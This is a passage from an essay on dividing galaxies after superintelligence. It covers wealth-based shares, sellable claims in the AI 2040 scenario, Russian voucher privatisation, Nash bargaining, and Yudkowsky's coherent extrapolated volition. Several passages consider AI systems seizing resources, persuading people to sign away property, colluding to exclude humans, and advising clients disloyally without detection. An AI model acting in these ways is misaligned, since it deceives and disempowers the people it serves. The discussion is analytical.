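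Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt this outcome. The one he takes most seriously is government. Voters might put up with billionaires while the economy needs them, but they might be less generous to immortal plutocrats who do no work. He is less convinced that large families will break up fortunes, because some of the rich will have few children and keep their fortunes whole.

He also points out that about 3,000 billionaires can't settle a galaxy of 400 billion stars by themselves. They would have to attract colonists, perhaps by offering better living conditions than their rivals, or create descendants to live there. Today's ordinary people might also become an aristocracy. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested $25,000 of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. After a thousand years of saving, anyone alive now could be vastly richer than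 a newcomer living on the basic income alone.

By early 2026 Alexander was more dismissive of the worry. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes capture by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between the death of everyone and abundance for everyone. He argues that ordinary people would be fine even then, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. In Alexander's worst case, an ordinary person would own a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

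The philosopher Nick Bostrom does a similar calculation in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). If one person with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of their resources, each person alive could have 10 solar systems. Bostrom adds that people might not find this promise reassuring beforehand, and that some wants depend on having as much as others.

Gifts on this scale would benefit people whose preferences level off far more than people whose preferences are linear. The owner of one moon has almost no influence over what happens in other galaxies. Most of Alexander's eight reasons have the same weakness, since a colonist can live very well on a world whose owner makes all the decisions.

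*dos capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, takes the opposite view of inequality. Its author would gladly become a thousand times richer and stop ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But the post acknowledges that people are often right to fear inequality, because the rich can turn money into political power.

### Whether property rights would survive

Dividing resources by existing wealth requires a superintelligence, or whoever controls it, to respect today's records of who owns what. *dos capital* lists this among Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions. It quotes Yudkowsky, who compares a human property claim against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

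The comparison is based on the idea that property depends on force. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any court or army. If it wanted the universe for its own purposes, it would have little reason to give it to humans. It could even take everything legally by persuading people to sign it away, because no human could bargain with it as an equal. Several AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid damaging fights and still leave humans out of the arrangement. Even a benevolent superintelligence would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

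People who take the property scenario seriously can accept much of this. If AI systems turn against us, nobody gets a galaxy, but equal shares and collective decisions would fail too. The dispute is about what happens if the systems do what their makers intend.

In that case, AI companies have little reason to build a system that redistributes the world's wealth according to its own moral judgement. Alexander's essay notes that companies and governments always have an interest in telling an AI to follow them. Companies now train their systems on written rules, which broadly require the systems to serve users well, obey the law and defer to the company. A chief executive who wanted a superintelligence to serve only himself would have to put that in the published rules or persuade the staff who train the system to conspire with him, and some of them might resign or alert the government. If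 superintelligence arrived quickly, there might be little time to replace the existing order, and money could keep its value.

This makes it possible for property to survive, but that depends on training that works in situations unlike any the system has encountered, including ones in which it could seize power. Rules written for a helpful assistant may not cover such situations. A system can also learn a rule and follow it in training without being disposed to follow it everywhere.

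Even if the training works, the company or government that gives the AI its orders could keep courts, money and markets and still decide that galaxies aren't for sale. Ordinary shareholders would have almost no influence over the instructions the system's makers write. If a small group took control, its members would be more likely to divide things equally among themselves than according to who owned how much stock. If an elected government kept control, it could tax the largest fortunes. The reply therefore gives a good reason to expect some institutions to survive, but a much weaker one to expect galaxies to be divided in proportion to today's wealth.

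Biology offers some support for property without a state. In the hawk–dove game, a simple model of animals competing over food or territory, a hawk always fights and a dove always gives way. An animal that fights for what it already holds, but gives way when another animal got there first, can do better than either. Wolf packs respect one another's territories to a surprising degree. But the rule works because a fight would hurt both sides, so it wouldn't protect humans who couldn't harm a superintelligence.

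People could also lose their property without anyone taking it by force. *dos capital* argues that if AI systems can own things, they will make better investments than humans and eventually hold nearly all the capital. Banning AI systems from owning anything would make it hard for them to do business. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay, also expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. He thinks that rapid change will create new kinds of capital and that AI systems will know much better than humans which kinds are worth owning.

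Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers will invest on behalf of human owners. Loyal advisers' knowledge helps their clients, but a client may be unable to tell if an adviser is disloyal. So even the slow loss of property depends on whether people can make AI systems reliably serve them.

Trammell and Patel also ask how ordinary people could keep political power once nobody needs their work. They suggest that people's ability to cause destruction might replace their ability to produce, and give them enough leverage to demand a say. Kulveit replies that the weapons people might threaten to use, such as engineered diseases, mostly endanger other humans. Such weapons would do less and less harm to a state that ran on machines, and would give it a reason to keep its human population small and under control. If he is right, voters could lose the power to tax the largest fortunes at about the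 time when taxing them mattered most.

### Profits and votes

One way to make property safer is to give powerful people a stake in protecting it. Bostrom proposes that AI companies sell shares to investors worldwide, with legal protections against government seizure. Influential people in many countries would then lose money if any government seized the companies. He intends this for the period before full superintelligence and leaves open what comes afterwards.

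Ownership would still be very unequal. Bostrom estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. He compares this with a project owned by the United States government, which would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 96% of the world's people would have none.

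His plan also shows that people can have a right to profits without an equal right to decide. In his example, all shares receive profits, but a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share carries 1,000. Suppose a company issues a million Class A shares and 10,000 Class C shares, and every share receives the same profit. The Class C holders would get about 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes.

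Bostrom suggests that founders might hold some of the Class C shares, but separate share classes could also spread power more widely. Investors could receive income from settled galaxies in proportion to what they paid, while each living person had one vote on how to use those galaxies. The rich would still have some advantage, since they could spend their profits on persuading voters.

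## The AI 2040 plan: sellable claims released in stages

If everyone received an equal claim to cosmic resources and could sell it, the rich might still end up with most of the galaxies, but they would have to pay other people for them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* ends with roughly this arrangement.

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group known for an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its new scenario, Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026, describes what the group wants to happen instead. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. An epilogue and a supplement titled "Space Governance Plan" describe the later division of the universe.

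### From equal claims to unequal holdings

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone gets a claim they can sell. A reader who commented on the plan puts each claim at an expected ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. People who care little about their galaxies sell them for assets on Earth. Wealthy people buy much of what is sold, so the final division reflects who was rich before superintelligence. Shareholders everywhere must obey a ban on torture and slavery.

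The supplement also suggests some ways to soften this result. People might have to wait before they could sell, which the authors call somewhat paternalistic. Governments might hand out 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. In the epilogue, a tenth of all resources goes to people who behaved altruistically.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the space material covers what type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. An auction can help even when everyone starts equal, because galaxies differ in size and distance. Suppose three people, each with 100 points to bid, must divide six near galaxies and 24 far ones.

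1. One bidder wants to exchange messages with her settlers, so she spends all her points on the six near galaxies, at about 16.7 points each.
2. The other two don't mind the distance. They spend their 200 points on the 24 far galaxies, at about 8.3 points each, and get 12 each.
3. An equal split would have given everyone two near galaxies and eight far ones. All three prefer the result of the auction.

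If people can bid with money, the result depends on who has it. Adults with more than $1 million together own about $250 trillion. At $1,000 a claim, they could buy half of the 10 billion claims for $5 trillion, or 2% of their wealth.

The reader who put a size on the claims doubts that so many people would sell. Giving everyone two galaxies floods the market with capital, and Earth may not have enough money to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Some holders might also keep their galaxies in order to be worshipped by new forms of life there. This doubt is reasonable if people hold out for a high price. At $50,000 a claim, buying half the claims would take everything the millionaires own. But people with no use for two galaxies have little reason to hold out, and if billions of them want to sell, they will undercut one another.

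Plan A would also make most people much less desperate for cash. In Alexander's account, a citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, both adjusted for a steep fall in prices. Someone on that income would receive $1,000 about every five and a half hours, so they probably wouldn't sell two galaxies for that amount. The rich would also have more to spend, so the number of sales would depend on how much of their wealth they were willing to spend on stars. People outside the richest countries might be more willing to sell, since the plan promises other governments a share of the wealth from AI but gives them little say in the deal.

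### What the authors recommend

The AI Futures Project recommends the international deal, which would make all AI research public and let companies in many countries advance slowly together. It treats the later events in the scenario as predictions of what would follow from that deal, and it lists the space supplement under "Speculative Analysis". In the comments on *AI 2040*, one author adds that people should in practice leave most such questions to AI systems by then, and that the epilogue only sketches what the answers might look like. The auctions, the waiting period and the 10% stages are therefore closer to illustrations than to recommendations.

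The AI Futures Project sketches them anyway, since it thinks most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, because the story exposes side effects that their supporters would rather not mention. The concentration of galaxies in wealthy hands is one such side effect, and the project acknowledges it in the epilogue.

Alexander explains that the team took the space material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too weird. A forum post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, argues that publishing the material at all makes the outcome more likely, since officials read the group's earlier work. It also predicts that people will shorten the message as they repeat it, and could soon drop the second half of "A permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in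 it is rich by the standards of 2026."

This critic considers the future in Plan A better than at least 95% of the futures they expect. They also set aside the objection, made in *On owning galaxies*, that property rights wouldn't survive superintelligence. But they object that even if everything goes as planned, letting people sell their claims produces an inequality that nobody can undo.

### Getting rich in time

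According to the supplement, if people expect bargaining power to decide how resources are divided, they will spend the years in which AI improves fastest competing for a stronger position instead of cooperating to reduce the danger. Giving everyone an equal claim is meant to remove that motive.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that sellable claims bring the motive back. Anyone who expects money to buy galaxies will try to get as much as possible before the sale starts. They may take reckless risks or resist safety measures that would delay their profits.

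This motive is stronger when claims sell for less. At $1,000 each, someone who makes an extra $1 million beforehand can buy 1,000 claims, or 2,000 galaxies. At $50,000 each, the same money buys only 40 galaxies. A low price therefore leaves sellers with little and gives everyone more reason to scramble for wealth in advance. Sellable claims still encourage a scramble less than a division by wealth alone, because someone who ends up with little wealth still has two galaxies to sell or keep.

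The tenth set aside for altruists should have the opposite effect, by giving people a reason to behave well while the outcome is still uncertain. The critic doubts this, and expects people who fear permanent inequality to accumulate what they can rather than count on a reward for goodness. They also think that people could easily game any test of altruism, and that this part of the scenario is among the least likely to come true.

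The size of the prize causes another problem. A tenth of the affectable universe is 2 billion galaxies. If 10 million people qualified, each would get 200 galaxies plus the 1.8 that everyone would get from an equal split of the rest. An altruist would then hold the equivalent of about 112 ordinary shares. The selfish researcher in the earlier example, who could launch her own risky AI project or stand aside, would launch it for anything over 1.5 shares. More than 2.2 billion people would have to divide the prize to keep an altruist's total below 1.5 shares.

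A careful judge could refuse to reward anyone who had gambled with other people's lives. With the help of superintelligence, the judge might detect most faked virtue. But the prize has to influence people years before the judge awards it, and they would need to believe that the judge would exist, would have 2 billion galaxies to give away and couldn't be fooled.

### What a larger share would buy

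*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that this inequality matters because it affects how long people live, even if a person with one galaxy can already have any luxury they like. Thinking and staying alive use up energy, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The owner of a single galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

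The critic also expects poverty to persist in other ways. People in rich countries seldom die of famine now, but some still die because they are homeless, have to ration their medicine or can't get treatment for a curable illness. Poor people in a far richer world might also suffer and die from things that more resources would have prevented.

The arithmetic of lifespans supports the critic less than it first appears to. A star like the Sun gives off about 10^44 joules over its lifetime, and an average American uses roughly 10 kilowatts, or about 3 × 10^11 joules a year. If a person could store all of the star's energy, it would last them more than 10^32 years at that rate, and the energy of two galaxies would last more than 10^43 years. Someone whose desire for more years never levelled off would consider a lifespan a thousand times longer than that to be a thousand times better. Most people's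 desire would probably level off long before then, although nobody has lived long enough to test this.

The real danger is to people who sell everything, because they would own no stars and depend on income or charity from people who do. A small inalienable share of ten nearby stars each would be enough to protect them, and they could trade the rest of their claim as they liked. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, which is ten for each of 10 billion people, and ten stars like the Sun would keep someone alive for more than 10^33 years.

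### The Russian vouchers

The critic wants to go much further and make the whole share inalienable. Holders couldn't sell it, pledge it for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. The post cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. Ordinary Russians received shares of state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade.

From October 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could sell, hand to an investment fund or exchange for company shares at an auction. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out most people's savings, and few people knew what a Soviet factory was worth. Many sold their vouchers for the equivalent of a few dollars, and others gave them to funds that later failed or disappeared.

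But much of the concentration came about in ways that a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented. In most large companies, the managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares on favourable terms, and the managers often gained control later. In 1995 the government handed stakes in some of the country's largest oil and metal companies to banks as security for loans, which it then failed to repay. Banks that helped run the auctions for these stakes often won them, directly or through associates, and paid low prices.

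The vouchers Czechoslovakia introduced in 1992 were closer to inalienable. People couldn't sell them, although they could later sell the shares they acquired with them. Investment funds still attracted most of the vouchers, some by promising enormous returns, and several fund managers later stripped companies of their assets.

A ban on sales doesn't prevent power from becoming concentrated if a few people manage everyone's claims or control the auctions. This is a serious problem for galaxies, because hardly anyone could manage one without help. Most holders would probably rely on an AI adviser, and if one company supplied most of the advisers, it might have more control than any buyer.

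Many Russians sold because they needed money for food, a reason that someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would not have. But sellers would know no more about the value of what they were selling than the Russians did, since nobody has bought or sold a galaxy. A waiting period would reduce this ignorance if people learned something about galaxies or their own wishes while they waited.

### Should holders be free to sell?

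Governments may face a smaller version of this choice much sooner if AI takes over most work and people need another source of income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares proposals for providing that income by how much control they give people over the machines that produce it.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
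|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private owners, whom the state can tax and regulate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Company shares, perhaps with limits on selling | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Ownership of particular machines | Each person, who can also shut down or destroy the machines |

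Kill switches, meant as an extreme case, would let people withdraw their capital much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. A sellable claim to a galaxy is a form of universal basic capital, and an inalienable share is a version that can never be sold.

Trammell and Ho start from the benefits of letting people choose. Anyone who receives cash and wants capital can buy it, so a government that gives out capital, or forbids people to sell it, needs a reason to overrule their choices. One possible reason is that people may save too little by mistake, because they are used to being able to earn a living and trust the state to look after them. For galaxies, this would justify a waiting period or a small inalienable minimum, but not a permanent ban, because someone who still wants to sell after 50 years of thought and good advice is probably not making a simple mistake.

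Another reason is that a sale can harm people who take no part in it. If a few owners control most of the capital, they may gain too much influence over politics. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* expects the rich to pay for laws that make them richer, which would then let them buy more influence. Each seller has only one ten-billionth of the total, so nobody can prevent concentration just by refusing to sell. Everyone might therefore sell even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

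This is the best argument for a rule that lasts, but it supports a limit on buying as much as it supports a ban on selling. If nobody could hold more than 1,000 claims, the galaxies would have at least 10 million owners, and most people who wanted to sell could still find a buyer. The limit would need to cover companies and trusts that buy on someone else's behalf, and buyers in other galaxies would be hard to check on.

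Trammell and Ho also point out that the state can sometimes manage capital more cheaply than millions of small owners can. A common fund could hold galaxies for everyone, pay for their settlement and distribute the returns. People would not have to run their own galaxies, but they would lose the freedom to use their shares as they like, which is the main attraction of individual shares.

Trammell and Ho are not sure that people need to control capital at all. They say it is perhaps too fatalistic to fear that democracies will stop supporting citizens whose work has lost its value. Developed countries already make large payments to the elderly and the disabled, and such payments need not stop. If they continued, a person who had sold their galaxies would have much less to fear.

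Banning the sale of shares also prevents trades between people whose preferences level off as they gain resources and people whose preferences are linear, which leaves both groups worse off by their own standards.

The critic accepts that a ban would block some good trades, but argues that the law already blocks similar ones. People can't sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery, and in the United States they can't sign away their future Social Security payments. Some trusts also stop beneficiaries from pledging money they haven't yet received. But the Social Security and trust rules let people spend each payment once it arrives. The closest equivalent for a galaxy would be to let its owner sell what it produces but not the galaxy itself.

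People who want to stay on Earth and care only about their own comfort can benefit from a distant galaxy only if someone pays them for it. The critic suspects that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home to Earth. But ships could never return from most of the affectable universe. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so even a delivery from there would take millions of years.

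Such people would look for ways around the ban. One could promise to fill a galaxy with whatever a wealthy neighbour liked in return for a house by the sea, effectively selling the galaxy. A rule strict enough to forbid this would also have to forbid friends from agreeing on how to use their galaxies together.

### A holder who sells early

Suppose Maria receives a claim to two galaxies and buyers offer $1,000 for it. Thirty years later, medicine has ended ageing, people have begun planning for very long lives, and the claim sells for $50,000. Assume that any money she saves earns no interest and that the population stays the same.

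| Rule | What Maria can sell at the start | What she has after 30 years if she sells all she can |
|---|---|---|
| Sellable at once | Two galaxies for $1,000 | $1,000, enough to buy back 0.04 galaxies |
| Sellable after 30 years | Nothing | Two galaxies, or $50,000 if she sells then |
| 10% released now, no sale of later stages | 0.2 galaxies for $100 | $100 and the prospect of 1.8 more galaxies |
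| Inalienable | Nothing | Two galaxies that she can never sell |

Selling at once costs Maria 98% of what she could have had. But the price could also have fallen. If engineers had discovered that ships could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, her claim would have shrunk a thousandfold, to 0.002 galaxies. Maria would have been glad to have the $1,000, and the buyer would have borne the loss. Selling early therefore protects people against a fall in price, and a waiting period removes that protection.

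Whether Maria made a mistake depends on why she sold. If she never cares about anything beyond Earth, $1,000 is better than two galaxies she won't use. If she sold because she couldn't imagine living for a million years and now expects to, selling early harmed her. Her preferences changed because the world changed in a way many people could have foreseen, though perhaps not Maria.

Staged release protects her only if she can't sell the later stages in advance. Otherwise a buyer can offer $1,000 for everything she will ever receive, which leads to the outcome in the first row of the table. Trammell and Ho discuss the same problem with a basic income, which people could borrow against until they had nothing left to live on. They suggest governments might limit such borrowing, as they do for Social Security.

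### Leaving most of it for later

Staged release would also help people not yet born. If each stage were divided equally among everyone alive at the time, a child born 90 years from now would miss the first 10% but share in the second. If the population had doubled to 20 billion by then, each person would receive a tenth of a galaxy from that stage.

The length of the delays matters because the expansion of space keeps putting more galaxies out of reach of anyone who hasn't already set out. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth and last stage would come after about 10 billion years, when a large part of the affectable universe would be out of reach. Releasing 10% every century would take 900 years and put about 2,700 of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach. Settlers could avoid even that loss by setting out early and holding the unreleased galaxies in trust.

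*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests dividing the universe's resources by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. If a round went badly, they could correct the rules before the next one.

Shells of equal thickness would contain very unequal amounts. There are only around 10 million stars within 1,000 light years of the Sun, or one for every thousand people. The shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda would be almost empty, while one near the edge of the affectable universe would contain about 3,600 galaxies. Reaching that edge would take about 16.5 million rounds. Fixed percentages avoid these problems, but the idea behind the shells is sensible, because nobody needs to own a galaxy that no ship can reach for millions of years. Even releasing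 10% now goes far beyond any practical need. The most likely reason to do it is that people may not support a deal that gives them nothing definite.

Waiting may change what voters will accept. The critic believes that large-scale redistribution of wealth will remain politically impossible, so they prefer a scheme that doesn't need it. A commenter disagrees, arguing that people now defend inequality as a reward for hard work and talent, or tolerate it because they hope to become rich, and that neither reason would make much sense once AI did all the work. If the commenter is right, people deciding on later stages would choose a more equal division than people would today. Forethought also favours delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary, to keep options open.

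The first stage could undermine the later ones, because whoever buys most of the first 10% would have 2 billion galaxies' worth of resources to influence them with. The critic raises a milder version of this problem. People might use the resources they already hold to improve their own minds and then win every later competition, so the rules would need to adjust for that. Dividing each stage equally would remove the need for competition, but it would bring back the incentive to make copies before each release.

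The plan also needs a way to stop settlers from taking unreleased galaxies. The supplement briefly suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent guard, which would prevent the new colony from launching probes to seize resources that belong to others. In the version developed in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the guard would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the guard, and it would accept changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.

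Punishing a thief from a distance wouldn't work, because neighbouring galaxies might not learn of the theft for millions of years. But a guard powerful enough to prevent theft is a form of lock-in too. A fault shared by all the guards would expose every colony, while using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the guards unless people could be sure they would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

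Even if they released only 10% of the galaxies, the people who send the first probes would therefore have to decide for good whose later instructions the guards should obey and how anyone far from Earth could tell that those instructions were genuine.

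## One collective decision, by vote or by an AI that works out what people want

A vote of everyone could decide what happens to every galaxy, as well as give orders to the guards on distant probes. People want different things, so they would first need a rule for combining billions of opinions into one plan, and different rules can produce very different plans from the same opinions.

### Three rules for a 60–40 split

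Suppose, as before, that 60% of people want the galaxies full of cities and 40% want them left wild, and that everyone has linear preferences.

Under majority rule, the 60% can put cities everywhere, and the other side would get nothing even if it made up 49% of the population.

A lottery weighted by votes gives the smaller side a chance of getting its plan. Everyone fills in a ballot, one is drawn at random, and the plan on it applies everywhere. If 60% of people vote for cities and 40% for wilderness, cities have a 60% chance of filling the universe and wilderness has a 40% chance. Nobody gains by voting for anything except their favourite plan, because a ballot only matters if it is drawn.

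As with the earlier coin toss, someone with linear preferences would consider this chance as good as a guaranteed 40% of the galaxies, while someone whose preferences level off would much prefer the guaranteed 40%. The official could reduce the risk by drawing a new ballot for each galaxy. Over 20 billion draws, the luck nearly cancels out, and cities get 12 billion galaxies, give or take about 70,000.

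Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses a division without relying on chance. It starts from the disagreement point, what each person would get if the group failed to agree. A person's gain from a plan is how much better the plan is for them than the disagreement point. Among the plans that leave nobody worse off than at that point, Nash's rule picks the one where multiplying everyone's gains together gives the largest number.

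Suppose that failing to agree leads to a war that leaves neither side with anything it values. If cities get a fraction *x* of the galaxies, 60 of every 100 people gain *x* and the other 40 gain 1 − *x*.

- Product of gains = *x*^60 × (1 − *x*)^40
- This is largest when 60/*x* = 40/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.6

Cities get 60% of the galaxies and 40% stay wild. Equal individual shares would give the same result if nobody traded. With more than two groups, each still gets a fraction of the galaxies equal to its fraction of the population, provided each has linear preferences and wants something the others don't.

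This result depends on multiplying the gains. If the rule added them, the total would be 60*x* + 40(1 − *x*), or 40 + 20*x*. That is largest when *x* is 1, so the majority would again get everything.

### What the bargain depends on

The 60–40 split comes from treating each person as a separate bargainer. If each side sent a single negotiator, the product would be *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest at one half, so the smaller side would get as much as the larger one. If each of the UN's 193 member states bargained as one party for as many galaxies as possible, each would get about 100 million, which is about 10,000 galaxies for each person in Tuvalu and less than a tenth of a galaxy for each person in India.

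The disagreement point matters just as much. Suppose failing to agree would lead to a war that leaves the city side with half the galaxies and the wilderness side with a tenth, and ruins the rest. The two gains are *x* − 0.5 and 0.9 − *x*, and the product is largest when cities get 74%. The city side gets 14 percentage points more than before because it would do better in a war.

Peaceful disagreement points can cause trouble too. If failing to agree meant that nobody left the solar system, all the other galaxies would stay wild, and the wilderness side would already have everything it wanted. Even one city beyond the solar system would make that side worse off, so a rule that leaves nobody worse off would forbid it. Someone has to choose the disagreement point before the bargaining starts, and that choice can determine most of the outcome.

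A natural fallback if bargaining fails is an equal individual share for everyone, but the bargain would then help only people who could benefit from trading their shares. Two sides with linear preferences who want opposite things would have nothing to bargain over, because every galaxy one side gains is one the other loses.

Nash bargaining can also divide resources very unequally when people's preferences have different shapes. Suppose ten people must divide a trillion stars, and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. Four have linear preferences, and six have the levelling-off preferences described earlier, scoring 100 × *s*/(*s* + 1) points for *s* stars. If each linear person gets *t* stars and each of the other six gets *s*, the product of all ten scores is largest when *s* × (*s* + 1) = *t*.

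| | Equal shares | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six with levelling-off preferences | 100 billion stars | about 500,000 stars |
| Each of the four with linear preferences | 100 billion stars | about 250 billion stars |

The six lose less than a thousandth of a point each, and the four get two and a half times as much. If people had claims they could sell, they might reach a similar division by trading, but the six would then receive something in return for their stars, which they don't here.

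Nash's rule protects against one kind of exaggeration. If someone claims that everything matters to them ten times as much as they first said, every plan's product rises tenfold, so the ranking of the plans stays the same.

### Majorities that never settle

Majority rule has another problem when people vote on how to divide something. Suppose three groups of equal size, A, B and C, each vote for whichever division gives them the most.

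1. The first plan gives half of the galaxies to A, half to B and nothing to C, or (1/2, 1/2, 0).
2. C proposes (0, 2/3, 1/3). B and C both gain, so the new plan wins by two groups to one.
3. A now has nothing and proposes (1/3, 0, 2/3). A and C both gain, so this plan wins.
4. B now has nothing and proposes (1/2, 1/2, 0) again. A and B both gain, and the voters are back where they started.

Equal division doesn't end the cycle, because (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) also loses to (1/2, 1/2, 0). A majority can replace any division, since at least one group always has something that the other two can vote to take and split between them.

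In ordinary politics this instability can be bearable, since a group that loses today may join the next majority. But if the vote settles the future for good, the result depends on when the voting stops, and whoever sets the order of the votes can largely choose the winner. Individuals could form majorities just as the three groups do, so a bare majority of 4 billion people could vote themselves about five galaxies each and leave the other 4 billion with none.

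Voting can reach a stable result in some cases. Suppose the only question is how much of the universe to leave wild, and everyone prefers plans closer to their own ideal. If we line up the voters by how much they want left wild, the middle voter's ideal beats every other plan in a majority vote. But in the 60–40 example the middle voter wants cities everywhere, so that stability doesn't help the smaller side.

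Requiring more than two-thirds of the vote for any change would also stop the cycle, because no two of the three groups could overturn a plan. But the rule would also protect a first plan that gave everything to A. People would still need to start from a fair plan, and some would rather have an AI find one than bargain or vote over it.

### Predicting what people would want

Voters can be wrong about what serves their own aims. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

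He proposes that a superintelligence do the same for all of humanity. It would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would need a model of each person's mind detailed enough to predict how their opinions would change with new knowledge, a year of thought or 50 more years of growing up.

The AI would consider people's wishes about their own wishes. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the AI wouldn't count the killing as something he wants.

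Some predictions of this kind would be much less reliable than others. Yudkowsky separates three problems:

- Spread: the prediction could go many different ways.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance: the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

When people disagree, the AI considers how strong and clear their wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. So if most of the city side had never given wilderness much thought, the wilderness side could win despite being smaller.

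The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and the most agreement to steer everyone towards one very specific future. Where it couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, it would shut down safely. Under these rules, the AI would probably leave most galaxies untouched for a long time, since few people now have clear wishes about them.

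Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules while he was still writing. He came to think that if the first version of the AI had to compromise on everything, people might never be able to replace it with something better. He wanted the first version mainly to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which could be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

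This is also his reason for starting with a collective decision instead of individual shares. A collective decision can give everyone their own share later. Once everyone has a share, he argues, nobody has the power to rewrite the rules that created the shares, so any mistake in them is permanent. One of those rules is who to include, and his plan starts with the people now alive and lets them decide whether to add chimpanzees.

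The argument is weaker than it looks, because a division into shares can include a way to change the rules, such as staged release. A collective decision can also end in lock-in if the majority starts by making its own plan permanent.

### Objections to extrapolation

One danger is that the majority turns out to be unkind. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people would care about fairness even after growing wiser. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by allowing it. They might also deny the 20% any say.

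He admits that his design doesn't rule this out, but he refuses to add a list of rights to prevent it. He thinks if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, someone he calls the Last Judge could review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. If the first design failed, the programmers could try others, but only up to about three in total, because with more attempts they could keep going until they found an outcome they happened to like.

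The Last Judge is a weak safeguard. A good future might shock anyone alive today, so the judge might reject it, and a clever AI might make a bad future look attractive. The judge also can't send the plan back with corrections. This protects humanity from the judge's own opinions, but it means a mostly good plan can't be repaired.

Critics also doubt that people would recognise the result as what they want. After a thousand years of thought, a person might want things that mean nothing to them now, and it isn't obvious that the earlier person should defer to the later one. One suggested fix is to have the AI work out what the wiser person would do to help the present one, and act only where many simulated versions of the person agree. This makes the results easier to accept but might leave the AI very little to act on.

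A simpler objection is that we could wait a thousand years and ask people what they want, instead of predicting it now. This is a good point about galaxies, since waiting would put only about 3,000 of the 20 billion out of reach. Yudkowsky could reply that someone has to decide what the first superintelligence does in the meantime, including whether it stops people who try to seize the galaxies. He expects direct votes to take over once people know enough that their choices match what they really want.

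An AI may also be limited in how well it could make these predictions. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a conscious person, and creating billions of them just to learn their opinions could be wrong. A less detailed model might be biased in ways that nobody notices. Yudkowsky hopes that predictions about whole populations will be easier than predictions about individuals. For example, an AI might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some statement.

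### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, relies less on people becoming wiser. He wants AI to follow a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning one that takes account of everything each person cares about and how much.

John offers this as a second-best option for people who would prefer AI to pursue their own values. They may have no control over what AI companies build, or may think it wrong to impose their values on everyone else. They may also see that if everyone tried to impose their values, the resulting race to build AI first would destroy much of what they wanted.

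One way to make the collective decision is for everyone to rate possible futures from 1 to 10. The ratings for each future are then multiplied together, and the future with the highest product wins. Suppose that out of every 100 people, one wants to prevent the suffering of wild animals, 49 want to spread nature through the galaxies and 50 don't mind either way.

| | Ordinary wilderness | Wilderness without suffering |
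|---|---|---|
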